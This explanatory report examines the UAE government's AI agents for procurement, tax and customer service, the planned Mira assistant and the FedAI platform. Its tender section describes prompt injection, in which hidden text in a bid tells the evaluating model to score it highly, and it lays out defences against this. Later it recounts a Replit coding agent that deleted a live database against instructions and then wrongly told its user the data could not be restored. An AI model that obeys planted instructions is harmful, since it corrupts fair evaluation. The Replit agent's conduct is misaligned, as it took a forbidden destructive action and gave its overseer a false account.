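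The six-minute figure is plausible for placing an order from a list, but it excludes finding suppliers and negotiating prices, which the finance ministry does beforehand. It may also exclude the technical comparison that the 2024 resolution requires before a catalogue purchase. A public tender would take far longer with any software, because suppliers get three working weeks to prepare their bids.

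The average purchasing time can also fall sharply solely because government bodies change how they buy. If every purchase used to take 60 days and three quarters are now made from the catalogue in a few minutes, the average falls by about 75 per cent even though the remaining tenders are as slow as before. To measure the agent's effect, the ministry would have to compare similar tenders with and without it, and count corrections and grievances as well as days.

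The savings figures have a similar problem. The 2026 release reports savings of more than 30 per cent "in federal spending" and a total of more than AED 100 million in the first year. If both figures cover the same purchases, those purchases would have cost only about AED 330 million, so the percentage probably applies to a small part of what the government buys.

### What the agent could do at each stage

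The agent's first useful job would be checking requests against the catalogue of about 120,000 products and services. Staff may search for "document scanning" when the supplier has listed "archive digitisation", and language models are good at matching such descriptions. An agent could also detect when a department has broken the rules by splitting one large purchase into several small ones to stay under an approval limit.

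Drafting the specifications is riskier. If the agent starts from an old contract, it may copy a requirement that only the previous supplier can meet, such as a particular file format or ten years of work for federal bodies. The tender would still look open to other suppliers. A simple precaution is to have the agent list every requirement that would exclude a supplier, with the reason for it, so that the department can delete those it doesn't need.

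Finding suppliers by hand has become harder. The ministry counted 5,800 suppliers in the federal registry in early 2025, and more than 17,000 had joined the system by the 2026 release. However, an agent that ranks suppliers by their past federal ratings will favour those that already have ratings. This matters most in limited tenders and direct orders, because any accepted supplier can bid in a public tender without an invitation. The rules can reinforce this preference by letting a body treat a supplier that passed its check as qualified for similar purchases for a year. They also partly counter it by requiring limited tenders to include at least three small or medium-sized firms, according to MOHRE, the federal labour ministry.

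Once bids arrive, an agent can check them in Arabic and English for missing documents, expired licences and prices that don't add up. Rules with exceptions are harder to apply. Winning suppliers normally provide a performance bond, a bank guarantee that they will do the work, but small and medium-sized firms are exempt. An agent that missed the exemption would report an exempt winner's file as incomplete, and the government body can cancel an award if the winner fails to submit required documents.

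The agent could also make the opposite mistake and let through a supplier that staff should have considered excluding. The grounds for exclusion include unpaid taxes and failure on an earlier federal contract. Neither is likely to appear in the supplier's bid, so the agent would need access to those records. Even then, most of the grounds are optional, so someone has to judge whether an old failure is serious enough to exclude the supplier. If a price is very low, the body must discuss it with the supplier and ask for a breakdown before rejecting the bid. An agent that skipped this step and rejected the cheapest bid as unrealistic would break the law.

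The rules are unclear in some places. In the English text of the resolution, one article gives the winner ten business days from the award notice to return the contract, and another gives 15 business days from receiving the contract. Since the government body may take ten days to send the contract, a supplier could already be late under the first article when it arrives. An experienced buyer would see that this can't be right, but an agent might apply whichever article it found first, and do the same in every tender.

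### Comparing the offers

Small and medium-sized firms receive a bonus of 10 per cent in the final score. If a large company scores 82 out of 100 and a small one scores 74, the small firm loses with 81.4 if the bonus is a tenth of its own score, but wins with 84 if the bonus is ten points. The resolution leaves the method to the ministry's procedures guide, which is available only in Arabic on the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Government Procurement Procedures Guide* page. An agent without the relevant passage of the guide would have to guess the method, which could change who wins the contract.

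Ordinary software should do this arithmetic. A language model is more useful beforehand, for example to find where each bidder describes its security arrangements and put the passages side by side. It could also score each passage, but the score may depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as the length of the text or the order in which the model read the bids. The law forbids evaluation by unannounced criteria, and a preference for long answers would amount to such a criterion even if nobody intended it.

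Staff can test for this without knowing how the model works by running the evaluation again with the bids in a different order and the company names removed. If the ranking changes, the offers are too close for the model to separate reliably and people should score them.

### Text in a bid that steers the model

A dishonest bidder could go further and write text for the model instead of the evaluators. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one body of text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. A sentence inside a bid can therefore act as an instruction, for example to rate the bid highly or ignore a missing certificate. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The bidder can hide the sentence from people by making it tiny or the same colour as the page.

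People have already tried this with academic papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. A government contract can be worth far more than a publication, so bidders have a stronger temptation to do the same.

The simplest safeguard is to convert each bid to plain text and compare it with what a person sees on the page. This exposes hidden passages, but not a visible one deep in a long document. Developers can also use a filter that looks for instructions, although it will miss unusual wording and sometimes flag innocent text, such as instructions quoted in the technical description of a bid to supply an AI system.

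A stronger approach limits what a successful manipulation can achieve. A model could read each bid separately and enter the price, delivery date and certificates in a fixed form, and a program could calculate the scores from the forms. Text in one bid could not then affect how the model reads another. The model might still enter a false value, so staff would have to check the winner's form against the original documents. They should also check some of the losing bids, because if the system ever reads two bids together, an instruction in one could lead the model to understate the other.

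An agent that can only write drafts for the procurement unit can mislead a buyer, but one that can also send messages might reveal a competitor's price, which the law requires federal bodies to protect. The resolution lets a body exclude a supplier for misleading information or unethical practices. This would probably cover deliberate manipulation, but proving who inserted a hidden sentence, and why, may take longer than the tender.

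### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made a much bolder promise about AI and tenders. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He promised to move tender decisions out of the ministries step by step and make tenders completely free of corruption.

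Rama argued that software can't be bribed or threatened. The opposition objected that a minister has to be a person and called the appointment unconstitutional. In a video address to parliament, Diella's avatar replied that the constitution refers to duties and accountability and doesn't require flesh and blood. Although Diella was presented as a minister, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

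A more practical objection is that the people who write the criteria, supply the data and maintain the system can be corrupt. In December 2025 a court placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender rigging. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella, but they involved the people in charge of the technology that was supposed to remove corruption. Rama's best-known announcement about Diella in the months after the appointment was his October 2025 promise of 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament, rather than anything about tenders.

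The UAE's agent has a smaller official role and leaves approval with employees, so it avoids the constitutional argument but not the practical objection. Whoever can change the agent's instructions can influence many tenders at once, so those changes need a record and a second person's approval, just as an award does.

Brazil uses AI in a more modest way. Its federal auditors have a system called Alice that reads published tender notices and alerts them to possible irregularities. Alice doesn't choose suppliers, and a false alarm mainly wastes an auditor's time. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, including procurement. It found that governments often struggle to get beyond pilot projects, partly because of skills shortages, old computer systems and poor data sharing.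 The UAE has an advantage on the last two because its federal bodies already share one purchasing platform.

### Buying AI

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet added a section on "AI procurement" to the federal government's financial policies, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The announcement mentions the section in one sentence, without details. The phrase probably means buying AI systems, because the finance ministry has used it that way before, but it could also mean using AI in purchasing.

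The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024) had already advised federal buyers to describe the problem first and to choose a technology other than AI if it solved the problem better. It also advised them to test a product before committing to it, consult the employees who would use it, and check it against data protection law. More than 400 graduates of a government AI programme were available as advisers. The new section may turn some of this advice into financial rules. Those rules would matter more now that federal bodies have a target for adopting agentic AI and less reason to ask whether they need AI.

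When an agent helps to evaluate bids for AI systems, one of the bidders may be the company that built the agent or the model inside it. Some partners in FedAI, the shared federal platform, may well compete for federal contracts. The procurement rules define a conflict of interest by an employee's interests, so they don't clearly cover software. The new section could close this gap by requiring buyers to disclose who supplied the agent and to evaluate that company's bids without it.

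## The customer service agent and the planned public assistant Mira

The customer happiness agent has a more limited job than the tax or procurement agent. According to Dubai Media Office, it only helps service employees find information, and the employees still deal with customers. Mira, an assistant that the government unveiled six months later and plans to open to the public in March 2027, will deal with customers directly and carry out services for them.

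### One enquiry, step by step

Officials haven't explained how the agent finds its information, but most tools of this kind use retrieval, in which software searches documents and records for material relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from the results. The model then depends less on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

Suppose a shop owner discovers that she paid AED 10,000 too little VAT six months ago. She writes to the FTA to ask what the penalty will be if she reports the mistake now.

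The system first has to find the rule. Developers have already split the authority's laws, guides and internal instructions into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the shop owner's question the same way and picks the few passages whose numbers are closest. This can find a passage about "voluntary disclosure", the legal term for reporting one's own mistake, even though she never used those words. If the system has permission, it also fetches her EmaraTax record to check whether she has already received an audit notice, which would raise the penalty.

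The model receives the question, the passages and the record, and drafts a reply. The penalty is 1 per cent of the missing tax per month, so she would owe AED 600 on top of the tax. An employee reads the draft, checks it against the linked source and sends it.

The weak point is the document collection, which may contain outdated guides. The penalty rules changed on 14 April 2026. Under the old rules, the penalty for a mistake reported within a year was a fixed 5 per cent, or AED 500 in this case. If the old guide is still in the collection, the search may well rank it first, because the search compares meaning and ignores dates, and a plain-language guide resembles a shop owner's question more than a new legal text does. The draft would then give AED 500. The employee would open the link, see 5 per cent in an official guide, and send the wrong answer.

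Comparing a draft with its source therefore detects misreadings by the model, but doesn't show whether the source is out of date. Developers can reduce this problem by giving every document a start date and an end date, which the system checks before it searches. Deleting old guides would cause another problem, because some enquiries are about earlier years.

The search can also find a rule but miss an exception to it 20 pages later, in which case the model will write a fluent answer without the exception. An experienced employee might notice the gap, but a new one probably wouldn't. Searching customer records by name can bring up another customer's file, because many Arabic names have several spellings in Latin letters, such as Mohammed and Muhammad. Searching by registration number avoids this.

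### The tax authority's earlier tools

The FTA had a similar tool for its staff seven months before the May launch. Lexis Middle East's *UAE: Tax Authority Launches AI Tools to Modernise Tax Services* (2025), a summary of a Khaleej Times article, describes FTAGPT, an internal system that answers employees' questions about the laws on VAT, excise tax and corporate tax. It mainly supports call centre staff and others who deal with taxpayers, which closely matches the official description of the customer happiness agent. The new agent may apply the same idea across the whole federal government, although officials have not connected the two.

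TARA, the FTA's other tool, is for taxpayers and runs on the authority's website. In 2025 the FTA added information about corporate tax to TARA, including returns and requests to reconsider fines. Taxpayers can use it to check the status of an application. The FTA also introduced predictive AI that identifies common filing errors and sends taxpayers guidance on avoiding them.

A wrong answer from FTAGPT may do less harm than the same answer from Mira, because an employee can catch it before it reaches the taxpayer. To illustrate with invented rates, if each tool answered 5 per cent of 10,000 enquiries wrongly and employees caught four out of five mistakes, taxpayers would receive 100 wrong answers through FTAGPT and 500 through Mira. New York City had this problem with MyCity, its public chatbot for business owners. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that MyCity had wrongly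 told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers.

The employee helps only if he or she knows enough to doubt the answer or has time to look it up. A call centre that measures its staff by speed gives them a reason not to check.

### The finance ministry's call centre

The most detailed federal figures on AI in customer service come from the UAE Ministry of Finance. In July 2026 it reported that its call centre had beaten all its targets for the first half of the year.

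| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries resolved at first contact | 97.11 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Service quality score | 92.41 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Customer happiness | 95.43 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Calls answered within 30 seconds | 93.40 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Average time to answer | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average time to handle a call | 4 minutes 35 seconds | 5 minutes |
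| Callers who hung up before an answer | 1.88 per cent | 5 per cent |

These are good results for any call centre. Younis Haji AlKhoori, the ministry's undersecretary, said they demonstrated the value of the ministry's investment in generative AI, but the table can't support that conclusion. It compares the results with targets that managers chose, and the centre may already have been beating those targets before it had any AI. The ministry writes that it "reduced" the time to answer and that the handling time "improved", but it doesn't give the earlier values.

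An earlier value would help but would not be enough, because waiting times also depend on how many people call and how many employees answer. The Erlang C formula, the standard way to calculate telephone queues, assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary in a typical way and that nobody hangs up. By this formula, if a centre with ten employees gets 100 calls an hour and calls average five minutes, callers wait 88 seconds on average. If an AI tool shortens the average call to 4 minutes 35 seconds, the wait falls to 39 seconds. If the centre instead hires an eleventh employee and calls still average five minutes, the wait falls to 34 seconds. Somebody who saw only the shorter wait could not tell whether the AI tool or the extra employee had caused it.

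Call centres commonly count an enquiry as resolved at first contact if the employee marks it so or if the customer doesn't call again within a set number of days. By either method, a confident wrong answer can count as a success. The shop owner who hears AED 500 has no reason to call back until the FTA charges her AED 600. If a chatbot deals with the easy questions, employees also get a harder mix by telephone, and their resolution rate can fall even though the service as a whole has improved.

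The ministry lists several AI tools in the centre. One analyses callers' tone of voice and choice of words to estimate their mood. Another turns calls into text and generates feedback and guidance for employees. This tool is the most similar to the customer happiness agent. Others serve customers directly, including a generative AI system that answers enquiries at any hour and "Chat with Documents", which answers questions from PDF files and user guides. An improvement in the totals would not show which of these tools caused it.

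The figures also cannot count as evidence for the agent launched on 20 May. The ministry does not mention the agent, and the call centre could have used it for at most six of the 26 weeks.

### A study with a comparison group

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured the effect of such a tool in *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper that the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in revised form in 2025. They studied more than 5,000 customer support employees of a large company that sells business software. The employees answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The AI tool watched the conversation and suggested replies and links to internal documents, which the employees could use, edit or ignore.

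The company introduced the tool to employees at different times, so the researchers could compare how much an employee's work changed after getting the tool with how much the work of colleagues who did not yet have it changed over the same months. If the first group went from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved problems an hour while the second went from 2.0 to 2.2, the tool's effect would be 0.3, because something else, such as a better product with simpler faults, evidently improved everybody's work by 0.2. Measuring only the first group would have put the effect at 0.5.

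With the real data, the tool increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent (14 per cent in the 2023 version). In the 2023 version, the gain was 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled workers, but the tool had little effect on experienced and highly skilled workers. Employees with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as employees with more than six months' experience who did not. The 2025 version found small gains in speed and small declines in quality among the best workers, who perhaps accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written.

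The researchers think the tool spread the best employees' habits, because its developers had trained it on past conversations, including those that went well. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which a single employee seldom sees but which had come up often enough for the tool to learn from.

This study is the best evidence that something like the customer happiness agent can work, and it suggests where such an agent could help. Corporate tax is new in the UAE, so even long-serving employees have little experience of it, and a tool that finds the right passage could help nearly all of them. But there may also be few good past answers to learn from, and a wrong reply about tax can cost a customer more than a wrong reply about software. The study measured problems resolved per hour and customers' reactions, but did not check each answer against the law. Its tool also used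 a much older language model than those available in 2026, so the effect could now be much larger or smaller.

The finance ministry could run a similar comparison cheaply. It would give the agent to a random half of its call centre staff for three months, record the same seven measures for both groups, and have specialists check a few hundred answers from each group without knowing which employees had the agent.

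### How reliably agents finish a customer's task

A search tool has to give an employee good information, but an agent that serves customers on its own also has to take the right actions. The best-known test of this is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an item in an order. The agent being tested talks to this customer, has to follow a written company policy, and can look up and change entries in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that changes the wrong order fails, even if it was polite.

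The test also measures whether an agent can repeat a success, using pass^k, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all of k separate attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks in a single attempt but under 25 per cent in all of eight attempts. The eight-attempt figure would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸) if every task had been equally hard, with a 61 per cent chance of success each time, and 61 per cent if the model had always succeeded at the same tasks and always failed at the others. The actual result was between the two because the model completed some tasks reliably and many others only on some attempts.

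In a public service, this affects fairness as well as quality, because two residents with identical cases could get different results without knowing why.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 99.3 per cent of the telecom tasks and 91.9 per cent of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a later edition of the test. These tasks come with a policy short enough to fit into the model's input, but government rules are too long for that. *τ-Knowledge*, published by Quan Shi and colleagues in March 2026, tests an agent that works for a bank and has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents before it changes an account. The best models completed only about 25 per cent of these tasks at the first attempt, and the share fell sharply over repeated attempts. They failed mainly because they didn't find the right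 document or misapplied complicated rules.

Another test from March 2026, *τ-Voice*, had agents do similar work by telephone. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks with clear audio and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise and varied accents. A strong text model completed 85 per cent.

More capable models have come out since March, so the current figures are probably much higher, but the order of difficulty has probably changed less. A federal assistant has to search a large body of rules, follow them across several systems and perhaps understand speech in a noisy room, which combines the conditions in which agents performed worst in the spring.

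### What Mira will do

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced Mira on 23 November 2026. Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services* (2026) describes a personal assistant for citizens and residents that will understand what they need, draw on information the government already has, prepare the documents and process the request. Users won't have to know which federal body is responsible.

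The rollout starts in March 2027 with services in residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare that officials consider especially important. All services are due by the end of 2027. Two days after the launch, the Cabinet reviewed the plan and instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira within timelines it had approved, according to Gulf News. It also set up executive teams to speed up the work. The Cabinet calls Mira the "UAE Government Concierge Agent".

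The UAE's schedule allows ten months from May 2026, which is fast by outside expectations. That month Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, described the same idea to The National (2026). A resident would tell a concierge that she needs to renew her driving licence and change her health plan, and the concierge would "make these things happen". Daley suggested this could become reality within a decade or sooner.

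The emirates already have apps that gather many services in one place. Abu Dhabi's TAMM has more than 1,200 and DubaiNow more than 380, according to Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). Mira may not replace these apps, because the Cabinet's order applies to federal entities, not to the emirates' own services. Unless the emirates connect their systems too, a resident of Dubai will still have to know which level of government handles a request, which Mira is supposed to make unnecessary.

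In December the government opened Mira Lab at GITEX Global, a technology fair in Dubai, where visitors can try services from 27 federal bodies. Ata (2026), in *UAE residents can now test the future of government services*, lists passport and Emirates ID renewals, traffic fines, employment contracts, medical appointments and permits to import protected animals. Officials want visitors' feedback before March. The lab should reveal confusing questions and missing steps, but visitors to a technology fair are probably more comfortable with such tools than the average resident. A trial at a stand also can't show how well the system handles millions of real records.

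### From informing to acting

If the customer happiness agent makes a mistake, an employee can delete the bad draft, but a mistake by Mira could result in a payment, a booking or an application in the resident's name. A resident can easily cancel a medical appointment, but getting money back from a government body takes longer. Suppose a resident has two traffic fines, intends to dispute one of them, and asks Mira to "sort out my fines". Mira might reasonably take this as a request to pay both, including the one he meant to dispute.

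Requests that involve several bodies are even harder. ORF Middle East, a think tank, thinks such coordination across departments could begin a new phase in public services. A resident who changes jobs may need a new employment contract, residency permit and identity card, each of which depends on the one before. If the contract goes through but the permit fails, the resident is left with only some of the documents they need. Software can cancel a whole transaction in a single database when one part fails, but this is harder across separate government bodies, especially when one step is a signed contract.

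The National Committee for Agentic AI, which leads the programme, published a guide in August 2026 for federal bodies that redesign their services. According to Al Bayan, the guide covers technical faults and exceptional cases, and requires a smooth transfer to a specialist employee when the agent can't finish. The employee should receive the full request and all the steps already completed, so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. The customer should then be able to ask about the result, correct it or object to it.

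Mohamed bin Taliah, who is in charge of the project's services work, said at the guide's launch that success would depend on whether the agent completes the service, not on how many messages it exchanges. This is a sensible measure and close to what τ-bench does, but an agent that completes the wrong service would also score well. The government would have to count corrections, objections and reversed payments as well as completed requests.

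### Identity and consent

Mira has to identify the user before it acts. Its predecessor is U-Ask, the government's existing assistant, which answers questions and guides people to services. U-Ask connects to UAE Pass, the national digital identity that residents use to log in to government sites, according to the UAE Government's *U-Ask* page. Mira will presumably use UAE Pass as well, though officials have not described its login.

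A login proves only that someone controls the account, so the system also needs to check whom that person may act for. A mother can renew her child's passport, and a company's employee may handle permits for 200 workers, but neither should have full access to the records of the people they act for. Employers and workers also have different interests, so if an employer asks Mira to renew an employment contract at a lower wage, the worker has to agree separately, from their own account and in a language they read. The lab's list includes issuing and renewing these contracts, so this will come up early.

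The August guide requires the agent to explain the steps and get the customer's consent before it takes any action. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) likewise limits the assistant to "permitted actions". How often the agent should ask is a matter of judgement. A renewal with ten steps could bring ten requests for approval, and most people would press "yes" without reading by the fourth. One approval at the start would be more convenient, but the customer may not yet know the fee or which documents the agent will send to whom. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent look things up and fill in forms without asking, but require approval before it pays, submits or shares anything. The approval request should give the amount, the recipient and the name of the person concerned.

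Aisha Bin Bishr, who used to run Dubai's digital government office, argues in her article on Mira that people must control their AI agents. That control is harder to have when the government provides the agent. A private assistant might advise a resident to dispute a fine or wait for a cheaper permit. Mira belongs to the body that collects the fine. It could give the same advice, but only if officials instruct it to, and a resident has no easy way to find out whether they have.

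Because Mira will use existing records, residents will fill in fewer forms, but they will also have fewer chances to notice mistakes in their data. Under the guide, federal bodies should not ask customers for information or documents they have already given to any part of the government. The Cabinet has also approved policies under which digital records are the official source of core data and entities collect data once and share it, according to Dubai Media Office. If a clerk typed a wrong date of birth, the error may spread from the identity card to the insurance and the school registration, though a correction to the shared record can spread just as far. Mira could help by showing residents the data it is about to use.

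### Language, and people who can't or won't use it

Mira will let people talk to the government in their own language, which could be its largest benefit in a country where most residents are foreign citizens. Officials have not published a list of the languages it will support. U-Ask works in Arabic and English and can translate its answers into more than 30 other languages. Translating only the answers is less useful than holding the whole conversation in the user's language, because the user still has to ask the question in Arabic or English or hope that the system understands another language.

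Translation mistakes matter more when the agent acts for users than when it only answers questions. A Bengali speaker who misunderstands an explanation of the rules can ask again, but if he approves a poor translation of an Arabic form, he may consent to something he didn't intend. The government could check for this by running the same few hundred requests in every language and comparing how many the agent completes correctly in each, since an average over all users would hide a failure in a language with few speakers.

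U-Ask offers text, voice and video for older people and people of determination, the official term for disabled people. Voice helps people who can't type or read well, but agents made the most mistakes with voice in the March tests. None of these channels helps someone who has no smartphone, or whose employer or relative holds the phone with their login.

The guide's transfer to an employee is the main protection for people whom the agent can't serve. The transfer begins during a conversation with the agent, so it does less for people who don't want to talk to the agent at all. Officials have not announced whether residents will be able to refuse Mira and still get every service from a person. The trend is towards fewer service counters. The government estimates that U-Ask and its other digital services have already saved 11 million visits to service centres. Most of the people who avoided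 a trip were probably glad to stay at home, but each saved visit weakens the case for keeping a centre open, and the people who still come are likely to be the ones who need it most.

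## The technical support agent and the shared platform

The Dubai Media Office says the technical support agent helps technical teams and "manages IT services", which could mean anything from sorting fault reports to repairing servers. If officials let the agent change live systems, a mistake by it could stop the other three agents from working.

### A fault report, step by step

IT departments track faults with tickets, which are records of a problem from the first report to the repair. Suppose 40 people report at nine in the morning that they can't upload documents to a ministry's permit website.

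The agent first has to classify the reports. It reads the 40 tickets, recognises that one fault caused them all and marks it urgent because it blocks a public service. But if one of the 40 people also saw a stranger's passport on the screen, that is a data leak, and merging that ticket with the other 39 would hide it.

To diagnose the problem, the agent searches the logs, the records of events and errors that programs keep automatically. They show that a disk filled up at 8:52. The list of recent changes shows that a technician switched on more detailed logging the evening before, and that someone else updated the website's software an hour later. Either change could have filled the disk. The agent can find out which by checking which files have grown. If it just assumed that the most recent change was the cause, it would blame the update.

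The growing files are the logs. The agent could delete the old ones, which takes seconds, or switch off detailed logging and move the files to another disk, which takes ten minutes. Deleting them may destroy records that auditors need, including records of the agent's own actions. If managers judge the agent by its average repair time, developers will tend to tune it to delete logs.

A technician then approves or rejects the repair. She needs to see the evidence, the exact commands, who will be affected and how to reverse the change. Her approval should cover only those commands, because if the agent could change them afterwards, it could run commands she hasn't reviewed.

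After approval, the control program runs the commands. The agent uploads a test file, watches the disk for 15 minutes and then closes the tickets. If the test fails, the agent should restore the earlier state and hand the case to the technician, because repeated improvised repairs on a live system can do more damage than the original fault.

If a technician needs two minutes to approve each repair, 500 repairs a day would take almost 17 hours of technicians' work, so an IT department will want the agent to do some of them alone. The new federal decree-law that The National reported may limit this, because it requires human review. The effect depends largely on whether the review can happen after the repair.

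### How the danger grows with permissions

An agent that can only read logs can't break anything, but it can leak what they contain, which may include names, identity numbers and sometimes passwords. Logs also record text typed by outsiders, so an attacker can type an instruction to the model into a login form, just as a dishonest bidder can hide one in a tender document. If the agent has read-only access, the worst likely result of such an attack is a misleading diagnosis.

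Resetting accounts is more dangerous because attackers ask for resets too. In July 2025 the US company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, alleging that Cognizant's staff had reset passwords for a hacker in 2023 without checking who was calling. An agent could be stricter than a tired employee if the control program refuses every reset until the caller has passed an identity check. If the model decides whether the caller is convincing, an attacker can keep trying different stories until one works.

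Changes to a live system can harm all its users at once. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the model ignores its instructions.

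The number of people a mistake affects can matter more than how often mistakes happen. An agent that resets 300 accounts a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes about two mistakes a week, each affecting one or two people. One wrong change to a login system that 80,000 employees share would lock all of them out.

Developers can limit the damage by giving the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that restarts a particular service, instead of letting it run any command. They can also make it apply each change to one server and wait before changing the rest. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped that precaution in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No AI agent was involved, but one with similar access could make the same kind of mistake.

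### From GovAI to FedAI

Permissions are easier to control if all agents run on one platform. In May 2026 the federal government had at least one such platform, GovAI, where the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 assistants. Officials have not said whether the four new agents also run on GovAI.

At the May retreat, Al Gergawi also described a programme track for technology and data under Al Olama. The track was meant to produce approved systems, procedures for adopting assistants and what Aletihad described as "a secure, high-performance infrastructure for AI models". FedAI came out of this track. The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which Sheikh Mansour chairs, reviewed the plan in September, and the Cabinet approved it on 25 November.

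In June the government started 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies were to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News. Those sprints should have ended around the time the council was reviewing FedAI. Bodies that built agents with other tools may now have to move them and test them again. Officials haven't published a plan for this, or said whether FedAI will replace GovAI.

FedAI lets federal bodies share the agents they build, and it will host open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Al Bayan describes this as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools. That is a sensible aim, because an employee who pastes a confidential letter into a public chatbot sends it outside the government, and a ban on such tools works better if employees have something else to use.

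Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai and a federal deputy prime minister, presented the platform's first partners on 27 November. He said the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. This suggests that much of the government's AI was still in testing six months after the four agents launched.

### The National AI Gateway

FedAI's entry point is the National AI Gateway, which has two different official descriptions. The Cabinet called it "a single secure point of access", Gulf News reported. Al Bayan describes it as where federal bodies can look up approved suppliers, available solutions, examples of use and the requirements for connecting systems.

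The gateway Al Bayan describes sounds like a catalogue, which would help a ministry choose an agent but not run it. In the software industry, an AI gateway is usually a program that every request to a model passes through. It checks whether the agent may use that model, removes sensitive data if the rules require it, forwards the request and records the exchange. FedAI's gateway may do both jobs, but only such a program could give the government a complete log or let it cut off a faulty agent immediately.

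The strategy's 90 per cent target for secure government infrastructure counts systems, regardless of how much work each one does. Suppose the government has 200 agents, of which 180 run on secure government infrastructure and handle 50 requests a day each. The other 20 run elsewhere and handle 1,000 each. The government would meet its target, but 69 per cent of requests would go to agents outside the secure infrastructure. A better target would count requests, or would require every agent that handles personal data to run on that infrastructure. The term "secure government infrastructure" also needs a definition, since it could include part of a commercial data centre that the government rents.

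### The first 17 partners

Al Bayan lists all 17 partners but doesn't match them with particular services. The table shows each partner's usual business, which is a reasonable guide to its role but doesn't confirm it.

| Partners | Usual business |
|---|---|
| G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42 | AI products, data analysis and cloud computing in Abu Dhabi |
| Etisalat, du | Telecommunications and data centres in the UAE |
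| Moro Hub | Data centres in Dubai |
| Microsoft, AWS (Amazon), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM | US cloud services, AI models and business software |
| Cohere | Canadian language models for companies and governments |
| Arabic.AI | Language models for Arabic |
| SAAL | Data analysis |
| Open Innovation | Software for managing the computers that run AI |
| EDC | Not stated |

The exception is Arabic.AI, which will contribute Arabic-language and "sovereign" AI, according to the company's press release, published by Wamda as *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). The company was founded in the UAE in 2008 and develops its own models. A specialist could be valuable because agents will have to read Arabic laws and forms. But the large international models also handle Arabic, and only a test on federal documents would show which is better.

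At least five of the partners sell cloud computing, and several offer language models. This gives federal bodies a choice and the government some bargaining power over prices. OpenAI is not listed as a partner, but its models may still be available because Microsoft sells them through its cloud.

### What "sovereign" can mean

Officials call FedAI sovereign, although at least six of the partners are foreign. "Sovereign" can mean that data stays in the country, that the government operates the system, that no foreign law applies to it, or that it would keep running if a supplier withdrew. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

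If a ministry uses an American company's model in that company's data centre in the UAE, the data stays in the country. However, the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. The issue has also come up in France, where the legal director of Microsoft France told a Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

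If the ministry encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, the company can hand over only unreadable data. Encryption helps less when an AI agent uses the files, because a model normally has to process readable text. Special chips can shield that text from the data centre's operator while the model works on it, but the ministry then has to trust the chips and whoever set them up.

An open model on the government's own computers comes closest to passing all four tests. No request leaves the building, and the developer can't switch the model off. The government still depends on foreign chips, and the most advanced ones need a US export licence. If the US refuses a licence, the existing machines would keep running, so the refusal would mainly prevent expansion. The government would also need staff who can run and update the model, and would have to accept that the best closed models may do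 some tasks better.

Using a UAE company doesn't fully settle the matter either. Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in the UAE's G42 in 2024, and G42's cloud business works closely with Microsoft's. It would be sensible to match the arrangement to the sensitivity of the data. An agent that explains public visa rules can run almost anywhere, while one that reads companies' tax records should pass as many of the four tests as possible.

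### One platform or many

Sharing agents could save a lot of money. Suppose ten federal bodies each need an agent that sorts incoming letters, and assume, with invented figures, that building one costs AED 1 million and adapting it to another body costs AED 200,000. Ten separate agents would cost AED 10 million, while one shared agent would cost AED 2.8 million. Sharing saves money whenever adapting an agent is much cheaper than building one. However, a fault in the shared agent, such as misreading handwritten dates, would affect all ten bodies, although one correction would fix it everywhere.

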